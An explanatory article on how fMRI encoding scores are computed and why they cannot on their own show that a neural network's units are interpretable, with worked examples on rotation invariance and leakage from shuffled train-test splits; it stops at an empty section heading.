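# Can fMRI encoding scores show that a neural network is interpretable?

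## How a neural network is scored against brain scans

An fMRI encoding score measures how well a neural network's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity when both receive the same stimulus. Researchers play a story to a person in a scanner, run the text through the network, and fit a regression that predicts the recorded brain activity from the network's internal activity. They then use the regression to predict the person's response to a story they left out of the fitting, and the score is how closely the prediction matches the recording. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models from 2023 to 2025 and found that 22 used this method.

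Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that the network's representations are brain-like, and sometimes as a step towards claiming that people can also understand them. Judging either claim requires knowing how the score is calculated.

### What an fMRI scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen distorts the magnetic field around it and weakens the scanner's signal, according to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*. When neurons in a patch of tissue become active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use, so the share of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is slow. In healthy people, it peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, and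 a further phase of about ten seconds follows, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*.

The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that usually measure a few millimetres along each side, and returns one number per voxel per scan. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* says a voxel contains "a million or so brain cells", a rough figure because voxel sizes differ. Logothetis (2008) argued in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* that this pooling limits the method more than hardware shortcomings do. In recordings from monkeys, the blood response that fMRI measures followed a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output, and sometimes stayed strong after the neurons had stopped firing.

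Pooling also hides what individual neurons respond to. A preference shows up in the signal only if many neurons in the same place share it, as *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* notes in its discussion. An encoding score therefore compares a weighted mixture of network units with the summed activity of very many cells, and never matches one unit to one neuron.

### From stimulus to score

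*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It uses brain scans of seven people who listened to autobiographical stories from the Moth Radio Hour. The researchers give the network the same words and save the activations of one layer, which are the numbers that the units at that stage of the network produce for each word. These numbers form the feature space.

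A whole-brain scan takes one to four seconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and a speaker says several words in that time. The researchers therefore resample the word-by-word activations to the scan times, here with a smoothing filter called Lanczos interpolation. Because the blood response lags, they then make four copies of the features, delayed by one to four scans (about two to eight seconds), and set them side by side, so a layer of 1,000 units yields 4,000 columns.

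The delayed copies let the regression estimate when each voxel responds. Every feature gets a separate weight at every delay, as explained in the tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025). A voxel that responds late gets larger weights on the longer delays, so researchers don't have to assume one response shape for the whole brain. In the tutorial's example data, models with delays predicted better than models without them.

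The researchers then fit one regression per voxel. Write $X$ for the table of delayed features, with one row per training scan, and $\mathbf{y}_v$ for the recorded signal of voxel $v$ over the same scans. Ridge regression looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}_v$ that make

$$\lVert \mathbf{y}_v - X\mathbf{w}_v \rVert^2 + \alpha_v \lVert \mathbf{w}_v \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, and the solution is

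$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_v = (X^\top X + \alpha_v I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}_v ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the error on the training scans. The second charges for large weights, at a rate $\alpha_v$ that the researchers tune within the training data. Without that charge a wide layer could fit the noise in the training scans. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), a study of film clips, used roughly 78,000 network features per stimulus.

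With the weights fixed, the researchers multiply them by the features of the held-out story to get a predicted signal $\hat{y}_{v,t}$ for each test scan $t$. In the Moth experiment nine stories serve for training and one for testing. Two formulas are in common use for comparing the prediction with the recording $y_{v,t}$. Pearson's correlation is

$$r_v = \frac{\sum_t (y_{v,t}-\bar{y}_v)(\hat{y}_{v,t}-\bar{\hat{y}}_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (y_{v,t}-\bar{y}_v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{y}_{v,t}-\bar{\hat{y}}_v)^2}} ,$$

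where a bar marks the mean over the test scans. Variance explained out of sample is

$$R^2_v = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_{v,t}-\hat{y}_{v,t})^2}{\sum_t (y_{v,t}-\bar{y}_v)^2} .$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures only whether the predicted and measured responses rise and fall together. A prediction with the right shape that is three times too large still has a correlation of 1. $R^2$ depends on the size of the errors, so it falls when predictions have the wrong scale or the wrong average level. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always predicting the voxel's mean, and negative for worse ones, with no lower limit.

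On held-out data, the variance explained ($R^2$) can never exceed the squared Pearson correlation ($r^2$), and the two are equal only when the predictions have the best possible scale and level. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) treats them as the same measure and groups the studies that use either variance explained or Pearson's correlation. This is convenient for a survey, but it can overstate how well a model predicts when its predictions are badly scaled. The choice of measure also affects how strong a result sounds, since a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to at most 9 per cent of the variance.

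The last step is to average the scores over voxels and then over people. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports this average twice, once as plain $r$ and once as $r$ divided by the noise ceiling. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score any model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. Both versions are called "brain score" in the literature, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. López-Cardona and colleagues use the term for the accuracy of the linear mapping, typically a correlation, while Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of 43 models in which Brain Score was a correlation divided by the noise ceiling.

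An average score can also combine many fits. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) used 55,200 ridge regressions over 131,065 voxels, one for each combination of 23 participants, two tasks, six models, eight layers and 25 timing settings.

### One voxel worked through

Suppose a layer has a single unit and the scanner takes one image every two seconds. The researchers keep two copies of the unit's activation, delayed by four and six seconds. The numbers below are invented.

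| | Activation 4 s earlier | Activation 6 s earlier | Recorded signal | Predicted signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scan 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | |
| Training scan 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | |
| Training scan 3 | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | |
| Training scan 4 | 0 | −1 | −1.2 | |
| Test scan 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Test scan 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Test scan 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Test scan 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

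In the training scans, each feature column has a sum of squares of 2 and the two columns do not overlap, so $X^\top X$ is 2 times the identity matrix. Multiplying the columns by the recorded signal gives $X^\top \mathbf{y} = (4, 2)$. With a penalty of $\alpha = 2$, the weights are $(4/4,\ 2/4) = (1,\ 0.5)$. The voxel's predicted response to this unit is therefore half as strong after six seconds as after four.

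Applying those weights to the test scans produces the last column of the table. The predictions and the recording both average zero, so there are no means to subtract. Their products sum to 5, the squared predictions sum to 5 and the squared recordings sum to 10, so $r = 5/\sqrt{5 \times 10} \approx 0.71$. The squared errors also sum to 5, so $R^2 = 1 - 5/10 = 0.5$.

Without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$), the weights double to $(2, 1)$, and so does every prediction. The correlation $r$ stays at 0.71, but the sum of squared errors rises to 10 and $R^2$ drops to zero, so the model does no better than always predicting the voxel's mean. Tripling the original predictions would leave $r$ unchanged and lower $R^2$ to −1.5.

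Four test scans are far too few. If the recording were independent, normally distributed noise, a correlation of 0.71 or more would still occur about one time in seven.

### Encoding and decoding

A decoding model runs the regression the other way, taking the voxels as input and predicting something about the stimulus, such as whether the person saw a cat or a dog. Encoding and decoding models both tend to use linear regression or something close to it. Press coverage of "mind reading" is nearly always about decoding.

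Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that successful decoding shows that a brain region contains some information in a form the decoder can use. This may be a weak result. A decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog should work even on signals from the retina, where the categories "cat" and "dog" are not yet represented. Only a test on photographs of other cats and dogs begins to separate the category from the image. Encoding is harder because the model must predict the brain response itself. It also runs in the same direction as perception, from stimulus to brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that encoding models constrain theories of the brain more strongly than decoding models do, but that a significant result for a single model constrains those theories very little, so progress depends on comparing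 many models on the same data.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues treat a voxel's fitted weights as its tuning, the combination of features that would drive it hardest. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that weights become hard to interpret when features are correlated or when a penalty shapes the fit. Both conditions usually hold in regressions on network layers, so a large weight on one unit is poor evidence that the voxel and the unit respond to the same thing.

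### From hand-made features to network layers

The first encoding models used features that people had designed. According to Karamolegkou and colleagues, Mitchell and co-workers predicted responses to 60 nouns in 2008 from statistics of how words occur together, Wehbe and co-workers described each word of a *Harry Potter* chapter with 195 features in 2014, and Huth and co-workers used 985 co-occurrence numbers per word in 2016. Vision researchers used filters that detect motion, or labels attached by hand to every two seconds of film. In 2018 Jain and Huth reported that a recurrent language model, which carries information forward from earlier words, predicted the brain better than fixed word vectors did. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, then fitted voxels to individual layers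 of language networks. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, soon became the standard source of features. This changed what a score means, because the columns of a network layer don't have names. Hand-labeled columns were named before the experiment began, so a good prediction supported a hypothesis that someone could put into words.

### Three senses of interpretability

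Interpretability researchers study whether people can supply the missing names. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe this research as the search for human-understandable explanations of a model's behaviour in terms of its inputs and internal structure. "Interpretable" can mean at least three things here, and a network may be interpretable in one sense but not another.

A network has **interpretable units** if a person can describe what each unit responds to, such as vertical edges, and that description predicts when the unit will be active. Many units fail this test because they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units and so has to spread them over shared units.

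Even if the individual units in a layer are unreadable, the layer as a whole may be rewritten in terms that a person can describe. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each pattern of activation as a handful of active features from a large dictionary. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) applies a sparse rewriting of this general kind to encoding models, using recordings of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. The researchers call the new features "(ideally) more interpretable". The hedge is fair because, although only a few features are active at a time, someone still has to check that each one has a describable meaning.

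A network's computation is interpretable if a person can describe what the network does in enough detail to rebuild it. He and colleagues use a cash register to illustrate the levels of such a description. The register adds numbers. It adds the last digits first and carries any excess to the next column, and gears or circuits carry out these steps. Anyone who knows what the register computes and the steps it follows could build another machine that adds in the same way. Labels for all the features in a layer would not be enough to rebuild a network, because they don't explain how the network gets from one layer to the next.

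## Stating what the score is supposed to prove

Researchers use encoding scores to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a layer's features carry information that predicts a voxel's response. A stronger one is that the network and the brain share a representation, and the strongest is that people can interpret the network's representation. Each stronger claim needs evidence beyond what supports the weaker one.

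A good score on held-out data is enough for the claim about prediction if the test scans were independent of the training scans. The claim of a shared representation also requires that the network and the brain hold the information in the same form and that both use it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the word "representation" only for activity that serves to pass information to other parts of the brain, where it affects behaviour. A successful prediction shows only that the information is present, and the features that predict a voxel's response may not be the ones that drive it. For example, a voxel that responds only to faces could be predictable from descriptions that never mention faces, if they describe settings where faces tend to appear.

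A network is interpretable only if a person can describe its features. Two systems can share a representation that nobody can describe, so we can infer interpretability from a shared representation only if someone already understands the brain's representation and that understanding carries over to the network.

### Using the brain to read a network

Several groups have tried to make that step. Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, reversed the usual practice of using networks to explain the brain. They used what neuroscientists know about visual regions to explain what the layers of image networks compute. Their tool, FactorTopy, fits one encoding model to all the layers of a network at once. For each voxel $i$ it learns a weight $\omega_{i,l}$ for every layer $l$. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the prediction is

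$$\hat{y}_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \sum_l \omega_{i,l}\,\mathbf{v}_{i,l} + b_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{i,l}$ holds the features of layer $l$, converted to a set of channels common to all layers. The model also learns which part of the image matters to the voxel and how to balance local detail against a summary of the whole image. A smoothness constraint gives neighbouring voxels similar choices. Yang and colleagues then colour each voxel by the layer with the largest weight, which paints the network onto a map of the cortex.

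Yang and colleagues fitted the model to scans of three people looking at photographs. To compare networks, they placed four levels of visual cortex on a scale from 0 (V1, the first cortical area to receive visual signals) to 1 (the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies). They then measured how steeply the best-matching layer rose along this scale. A steep slope means that early regions match early layers and late regions match late ones. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had the steepest slope, at 0.53. The final layer of SAM, a network trained to outline objects, matched mid-level regions, and they concluded that outlining objects is a mid-level visual task.

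These conclusions come from the map and could not have come from the score. The largest CLIP network tested and the largest version of MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, both had an average $R^2$ of 0.132, but their slopes were 0.53 and 0.20, respectively. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) describes this as a wider problem in vision research, where models that differ in many respects reach similar scores.

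Yang and colleagues also claim that networks with a more brain-like order of layers lose less when retrained on a small dataset. After retraining on satellite photographs, the average brain score fell from 0.131 to 0.112 for CLIP, from 0.128 to 0.113 for MAE, from 0.111 to 0.087 for SAM and from 0.128 to 0.082 for DINOv2. These results support the claim only weakly, because DINOv2 started with a more brain-like layer order than MAE (a slope of 0.41 against 0.32) and still lost three times as much. Yang and colleagues also measured the loss using brain scores and layer maps, which don't show how well the networks still performed their original tasks.

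In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) match voxels to features from sparse autoencoders and treat the cortex as a "functional template" for image networks. Their stated premise is that "we understand the brain much better than DNNs" (deep neural networks).

For some regions the premise is reasonable. Neuroscientists know that V1 responds to edges at particular orientations and that the fusiform face area responds to faces. If an unlabelled layer predicts V1 well and other regions badly, researchers have a reason to look for edge detectors there before examining thousands of units one at a time. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) found a pattern of this kind in an image network. The researchers assigned each voxel to the layer that predicted it best. One set of first-layer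 features predicted voxels with above-average accuracy only in early visual areas, and one set of fifth-layer features did so only in later ones.

Encoding models can also reproduce what neuroscientists know about a region. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers adjusted images to maximise a trained encoding model's predicted response for a chosen region. The images became larger in scale and more complex from V1 to V4, a mid-level visual area. Images for the face area and for MT, an area that responds to motion, matched the known preferences of those areas. Images for a region that prefers scenes had a consistent look but no recognisable category. The researchers call held-out accuracy "functionally incomplete" as a test of encoding models, because a model can predict well without anyone checking what it has learned about each region.

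### A rotated layer gets the same score

The score cannot show that a network's units are interpretable, because ridge regression gives the same predictions after a rotation mixes the units. If a layer's activations over the training scans fill the table $X$, rotating the layer means multiplying $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one for which $R^\top R = RR^\top = I$. This turns the axes but preserves all lengths and distances. Each unit in the new table $XR$ is a weighted sum of the old units.

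Ridge regression on the rotated layer, with the same penalty $\alpha$, gives the weights

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}' = (R^\top X^\top X R + \alpha I)^{-1} R^\top X^\top \mathbf{y} .$$

Because $\alpha I = R^\top (\alpha I) R$, the matrix in brackets equals $R^\top (X^\top X + \alpha I) R$. Its inverse is $R^\top (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} R$, so

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}' = R^\top (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} R R^\top X^\top \mathbf{y} = R^\top \hat{\mathbf{w}} .$$

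If the original layer has features $X_*$ on the test scans, the rotated layer has features $X_* R$, and its predictions are

$$X_* R\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}' = X_* R R^\top \hat{\mathbf{w}} = X_* \hat{\mathbf{w}} .$$

Every prediction is unchanged, so $r$ and $R^2$ are the same for every voxel. This holds at any penalty, so tuning $\alpha$ on the training data selects the same value for both layers. It also holds when the features include delayed copies, because each copy rotates in the same way and the combined matrix is still orthogonal.

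Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, is even less sensitive to the choice of units. If the original regression has a unique solution $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, replacing $X$ with $XM$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, changes the solution to $M^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, and the predictions $X_* M M^{-1} \hat{\mathbf{w}}$ still equal $X_* \hat{\mathbf{w}}$. The matrix can therefore stretch, skew or mix the units in any reversible way without changing the predictions. Ridge predictions can change under stretching, because a stretched unit needs a smaller weight, which is penalised less. For the same reason, a layer and its rotation may no longer give exactly the same predictions if every column is rescaled to equal variance before a ridge fit. Some other regressions, such as those that favour a few large weights, also depend on the choice of units.

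In a two-unit example of the rotation, one unit of the layer responds to colour (1 for red, −1 for green) and the other to size (1 for large, −1 for small). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives unit A, (colour + size)/√2, and unit B, (size − colour)/√2. The voxel responds only to colour. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the delays.

| Training object | Colour unit | Size unit | Unit A | Unit B | Recorded signal |
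|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Small red | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 | 2 |
| Large green | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | −2 |
| Small green | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | −2 |

In the original layer, $X^\top X$ is 4 times the identity matrix and $X^\top \mathbf{y} = (8, 0)$. With $\alpha = 4$, the weights are $(1, 0)$, all on the colour unit, so the prediction for any new object is its colour value. In the rotated layer, the weights are $(0.71, -0.71)$ and the prediction is (colour + size)/2 − (size − colour)/2, which is again the colour value.

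The two layers would therefore get the same score on any test set, but only the original has units that a person can easily name. Unit A is most active for large red objects, and its value is 0 for both small red and large green ones. The rotation need not affect the network's behaviour either, because the next layer's weights can undo it. Two networks could give identical answers and have identical encoding scores even though only one had readable units.

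This rules out the score as evidence that individual units are interpretable, but not as evidence for every sense of interpretability. Anyone who knew $R$ could turn units A and B back into colour and size, so the rotated layer as a whole is no harder to describe once someone has found the right axes. The score doesn't help find those axes, because every rotation gets the same score.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas state the general principle that an encoding model's success supports the distribution of voxel responses its features imply, and that infinitely many other feature sets imply the same distribution. They use the term "feature fallacy", which they credit to Diedrichsen, for treating this success as evidence for the particular features chosen.

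### Predicting binary digits from decimal ones

Rotated layers contain the same information up to a change of axes, but codes that differ more deeply can also predict one another. Researchers showed this in a simulation with the numbers from 0 to 99,999. They used each number's five decimal digits as its features and its 17 binary digits as the responses of 17 imaginary voxels. They fitted linear regressions on 90 per cent of the numbers and predicted the binary patterns of the rest. They then ranked how close each prediction was to the correct pattern, compared with the patterns of all the other test numbers. The average rank was 0.70, on a scale where 1 means that the correct pattern was the closest and guessing would average about 0.5.

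The regression succeeded because both codes depend on the size of the number. The leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit nearly determines it. The last binary digit shows only whether the number is odd, and a linear regression on the decimal digits explains about 3 per cent of its variance. No binary digit stands for a decimal digit, yet a researcher who saw only the successful prediction might have concluded that the voxels encode decimal digits. Similarly, a brain region that researchers can predict from a network's features may use a different code that is systematically related to those features.

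One way to decide whether two codes are of the same kind is to ask whether their features match one to one. Replacing each decimal digit with its own letter passes this test, because only the symbols change. Binary digits fail it, even though binary and decimal both use the position of a digit to show its value. Units A and B above also fail.

The simulation also shows that the score can reveal a difference between two codes. The same procedure was perfectly accurate with a code that matched the decimal digits one to one, so the shortfall to 0.70 came from the mismatch between the codes. In a brain scan, noise also lowers the score, so researchers need a noise ceiling to judge how much of the gap is due to the features. Even a feature set that scores higher than the others may only be more closely related to the brain's code than they are, without matching it.

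### The kinds of neural code that fMRI can detect

A claim that a network and a brain share a code also depends on how much of the brain's code the scanner can record. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love (2017) infer properties of that code from the fact that fMRI works at all. Because a voxel pools activity over time as well as space, two patterns with the same total look identical, just as 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both make 8. fMRI can therefore detect a code that uses firing rates, but it would miss one in which neurons marked a strong stimulus by firing in bursts without firing more overall.

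Guest and Love add a requirement they call functional smoothness, which means that similar stimuli must produce similar responses. Some useful codes don't meet it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, assigns each input an arbitrary output, so the codes for a robin and a sparrow would be no more alike than those for a robin and a car. A region that used only such codes could store all the information it needed, but fMRI would find no similarity structure there. Since fMRI does find such structure in many regions, Guest and Love conclude that the brain must use some smooth codes, but not that it uses only smooth codes.

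They also tested which artificial networks are smooth. In networks with random weights, the correlation between the similarity of inputs and the similarity of outputs was 0.86 after one layer and 0.22 after eight. A trained image network, Inception-v3, showed a comparable decline. In a middle layer, lions resembled robins more than guitars, but in a late layer, mopeds were no more similar to sports cars than to robins.

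These results weaken the case for a shared representation in two ways. A score compares the network only with the part of the neural code that remains after the scanner's averaging, so the network and the brain can score well and still differ greatly in the rest. Smoothness, the property that fMRI depends on, is also easy to achieve, since a single layer of random weights provides it. Guest and Love describe the output of a random layer as "completely nonsensical to the human eye", although it preserves the similarities between inputs, so a representation can be smooth without being readable.

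### Whether a region's label transfers to a layer

Someone who uses brain maps to read networks can accept all of this and still argue that the map could label whole layers, even if it cannot label units. Rotating a layer doesn't change its score in any region, so it doesn't change which layer best predicts each region.

The two-unit example shows a problem with this reply. The layer predicted a colour voxel as well as possible, but half of the layer's content was about size. A regression finds the weighted sum of units that best predicts the voxel and ignores everything else in the layer. A region's label therefore applies to at most one direction in the layer and gives no information about what the other directions represent.

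The label may also explain little. "Responds to faces" describes which images activate a region, but not how the region distinguishes a face from other objects. Neuroscientists are still working out what the visual regions represent, and *BrainExplore* (2025) searches on a large scale for interpretable representations in the human brain itself. The order of the regions is also an uncertain template. Yang and colleagues treat visual cortex as a sequence of levels and leave out feedback, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that about a third of the possible connections between pairs of primate visual areas exist, so the areas don't form a simple chain. The regions also differ between people. In the FactorTopy maps, a face region appeared in one person but not in the other two.

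Several layers may predict a brain region about equally well, and then it is unclear which layer should get the region's label. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) reports that regions on the ventral visual pathway, which handles object recognition, matched layers 4 to 7 of one image network, layers 3 to 5 of another and layer 3 of a third. The problem is worse in language models. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports that scores rose from the early layers to a peak in the middle ones, and that the curves were similar across regions up to that peak. If the middle layers best predict most regions, the regions' different labels cannot all describe what sets those layers apart.

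A tidy map can partly reflect how researchers built it. Yang and colleagues found that their smoothness constraint made the choice of layers much more certain. In *The Visual Target Matters* (2026), a model that retrieves images from brain activity learned four components, each drawing on a different depth of an image network. The pattern was almost identical across people (similarity of 0.991 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match). But the researchers had initialized the components in that order, and they warn that the result does not establish any biological correspondence.

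The most direct test of a label is to change the network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected from the label. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, did this with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. He estimated a pattern of brain activity for each word in a set of stories, extracted 20 axes from these patterns and fitted a regression from a small language model's activations to the axes. One axis tracked word frequency. Adding the matching direction to the model's activations shifted the word frequency of its text by 0.92 standard deviations, while a random direction had no effect.

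So the prediction from the label was correct, but the label hadn't come from brain data alone. Andric had used word frequency as an input when estimating the brain patterns. When he removed it, the correlation between the old and new versions of the axis was only 0.19, so he treats the axis as supervised. A direction computed without brain data, from the model's activations for common and rare words, produced a larger shift of 1.67 standard deviations. Andric argues that the brain data still contributed something, because the two directions were almost unrelated and only the brain-derived one made the text more fluent. His check against fMRI was weak. Word frequency had an average correlation of 0.082 with the recordings, compared with 0.073 by chance, and the results varied from person to person.

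## Splitting the scans into training and test data

Even the weakest claim, that a layer's features predict a voxel's response, holds only if the test scans are independent of the training scans. Researchers usually take both sets from the same recordings, which they split in one of two ways. A contiguous split puts all of each passage, story or scan in either the training data or the test data. A shuffled split assigns single time points or sentences at random, so a test sentence often has neighbours from its own passage in the training data.

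### How a shuffled split leaks

Scans taken close together resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. The slow blood response to one sentence overlaps with the response to the next, and the scanner's signal can drift. This resemblance is called autocorrelation.

An equivalent way of writing the ridge solution shows how autocorrelation raises the score. If $X$ holds the training features, $X_*$ the test features and $\mathbf{y}$ the training recordings of one voxel, the predictions are

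$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_* = X_*(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y} = X_*X^\top (XX^\top + \alpha I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training recordings. The table $X_*X^\top$ contains the similarity (the dot product) between the features of each test scan and those of each training scan, and training scans with similar features tend to get more weight. If a feature space gives neighbouring sentences similar values, the prediction for a test sentence is therefore close to an average of the recordings made just before and after it. This can happen even if the features carry no information about what the sentences mean.

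In the simplest case, the features only mark which passage a sentence belongs to. Suppose four passages have three sentences each, and each passage has one feature that is 1 for its own sentences and 0 for all others. A shuffled split puts the middle sentence of each passage into the test set. The regression has no penalty, so the weight for each passage is the average of its two training recordings. The numbers are invented.

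| Passage | Sentence 1, recorded (training) | Sentence 3, recorded (training) | Sentence 2, predicted | Sentence 2, recorded (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The correlation between predicted and recorded signals is 0.85 and $R^2$ is 0.7, which would be exceptionally high for real scans. With a contiguous split that holds out all of passage D, the score drops sharply. The column for D is all zeros in the training data, so it gets no weight, and the prediction is the same for all three of D's sentences.

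### The Pereira reading data

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi et al., 2024) measured this leak in a widely used dataset from Pereira et al. (2018). In one experiment, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each (384 sentences). In the other, six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences (243 sentences). Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap, with an extra four seconds between passages. The dataset has one brain response per sentence, averaged over three readings.

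The choice of split matters for these data because an influential study relied on them. In 2021, Schrimpf and co-workers used shuffled splits to compare 43 language models on this dataset and two others. GPT2-XL, a 48-layer network that predicts the next word of a text, scored highest and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Schrimpf and co-workers took this as evidence that the brain may also work to predict the next word.

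Feghhi and colleagues scored every layer of GPT2-XL with both kinds of split. The middle layers scored worst with shuffled splits, behind the early and late layers, but best with contiguous splits. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.929 in the 384-sentence experiment and −0.764 in the 243-sentence one. The leak therefore changed the ranking of the layers as well as their scores. Anyone who used the shuffled scores to pick the best layer, or to match layers to brain regions, would have favoured the layers that do worst on new passages.

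They then built a feature space that contains only timing information, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It starts as a table with one row and one column per sentence, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A smoothing filter spreads each 1 over neighbouring sentences in the same passage but never across a passage boundary, so only sentences from the same passage have overlapping features. These features are a slightly finer version of the passage markers in the table above, and for the same reason they cannot predict anything about a passage missing from the training data.

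With shuffled splits, OASM scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments. To find out how much of GPT2-XL's success it could account for, Feghhi and colleagues also fitted both feature spaces together and calculated

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{OASM}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right) \times 100\% .$$

The numerator is what GPT2-XL adds to a model that already has the timing features. $\Omega$ is 100 per cent if GPT2-XL adds nothing and zero if it adds as much as it explains alone. For each voxel, they used the best-performing combination of features, so that overfitting to extra features could not lower the score. OASM accounted for 81.5 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 62.7 per cent in the 243-sentence one.

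Some of the variance that OASM predicts probably comes from language, because sentences from the same passage also share a topic and vocabulary. These percentages therefore don't mean that four-fifths of the score was noise, and the dataset gives no way to separate the language part from the autocorrelation. But OASM contains no information about any word, so a score it can match is no evidence that a network represents language as the brain does. GPT2-XL can easily predict the same variance, because its features for each sentence also depend on the earlier sentences and so tend to be similar within a passage.

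The other two datasets in the 2021 comparison also leaked. In one, electrodes on the brain's surface recorded five people reading isolated sentences, and OASM accounted for 56.8 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. The share may have been smaller because electrode signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI signals. In the other, five people listened to stories in the scanner, and OASM's $R^2$ was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

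### The follow-up and a reply

The same group extended the analysis to 45 models in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, published as Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. With shuffled splits, OASM again matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets. This held with or without a regression penalty and with all three methods of combining a sentence's word features. With contiguous splits, OASM's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also dropped but stayed significantly above OASM's, so the network does predict something about new passages.

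Several conclusions of the 2021 study no longer held with contiguous splits. Networks that process text only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, lost their consistent advantage over networks that use the words on both sides. Schrimpf and co-workers had also reported that networks that better predicted the next word had higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues tested this on networks that take context into account and found a significant correlation in 6 of 12 analyses with shuffled splits but in none with contiguous ones. The correlation returned only when they included models that give each word a fixed vector, and these models do worse on both measures.

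Nastase's *Open reviews* (2025) include a detailed reply to the preprint. Nastase, who works on encoding models of stories, agrees that researchers should basically never use shuffled splits on autocorrelated data, and calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps. But Nastase worries that readers will apply the criticism to studies it doesn't fit, having spot-checked papers from several prominent groups and found that they held out continuous stretches of data, separate scanner runs or whole stories. The preprint's three datasets are also small, with five to ten people each, and made up partly of short or isolated sentences. Nastase notes that two other studies did find the link between next-word prediction and brain scores. One scanned 100 people with fMRI, and the other scanned only a few people but played each of them five hours of natural stories.

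Hadidi and colleagues make a more cautious claim in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they attributed the interesting connections between language models and brains on these datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". In the 2026 abstract, they write that "some apparent alignment" arose in this way and that many studies avoid the problem. They identified eight studies with shuffled splits, and found only one among 28 language studies on other datasets. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. Their results therefore discredit particular findings on three datasets, but not most of the field's scores. Readers of older papers on these data should still be wary, because only one of the eight studies with shuffled splits clearly reported the shuffling.

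### Scan edges remain when whole stories are held out

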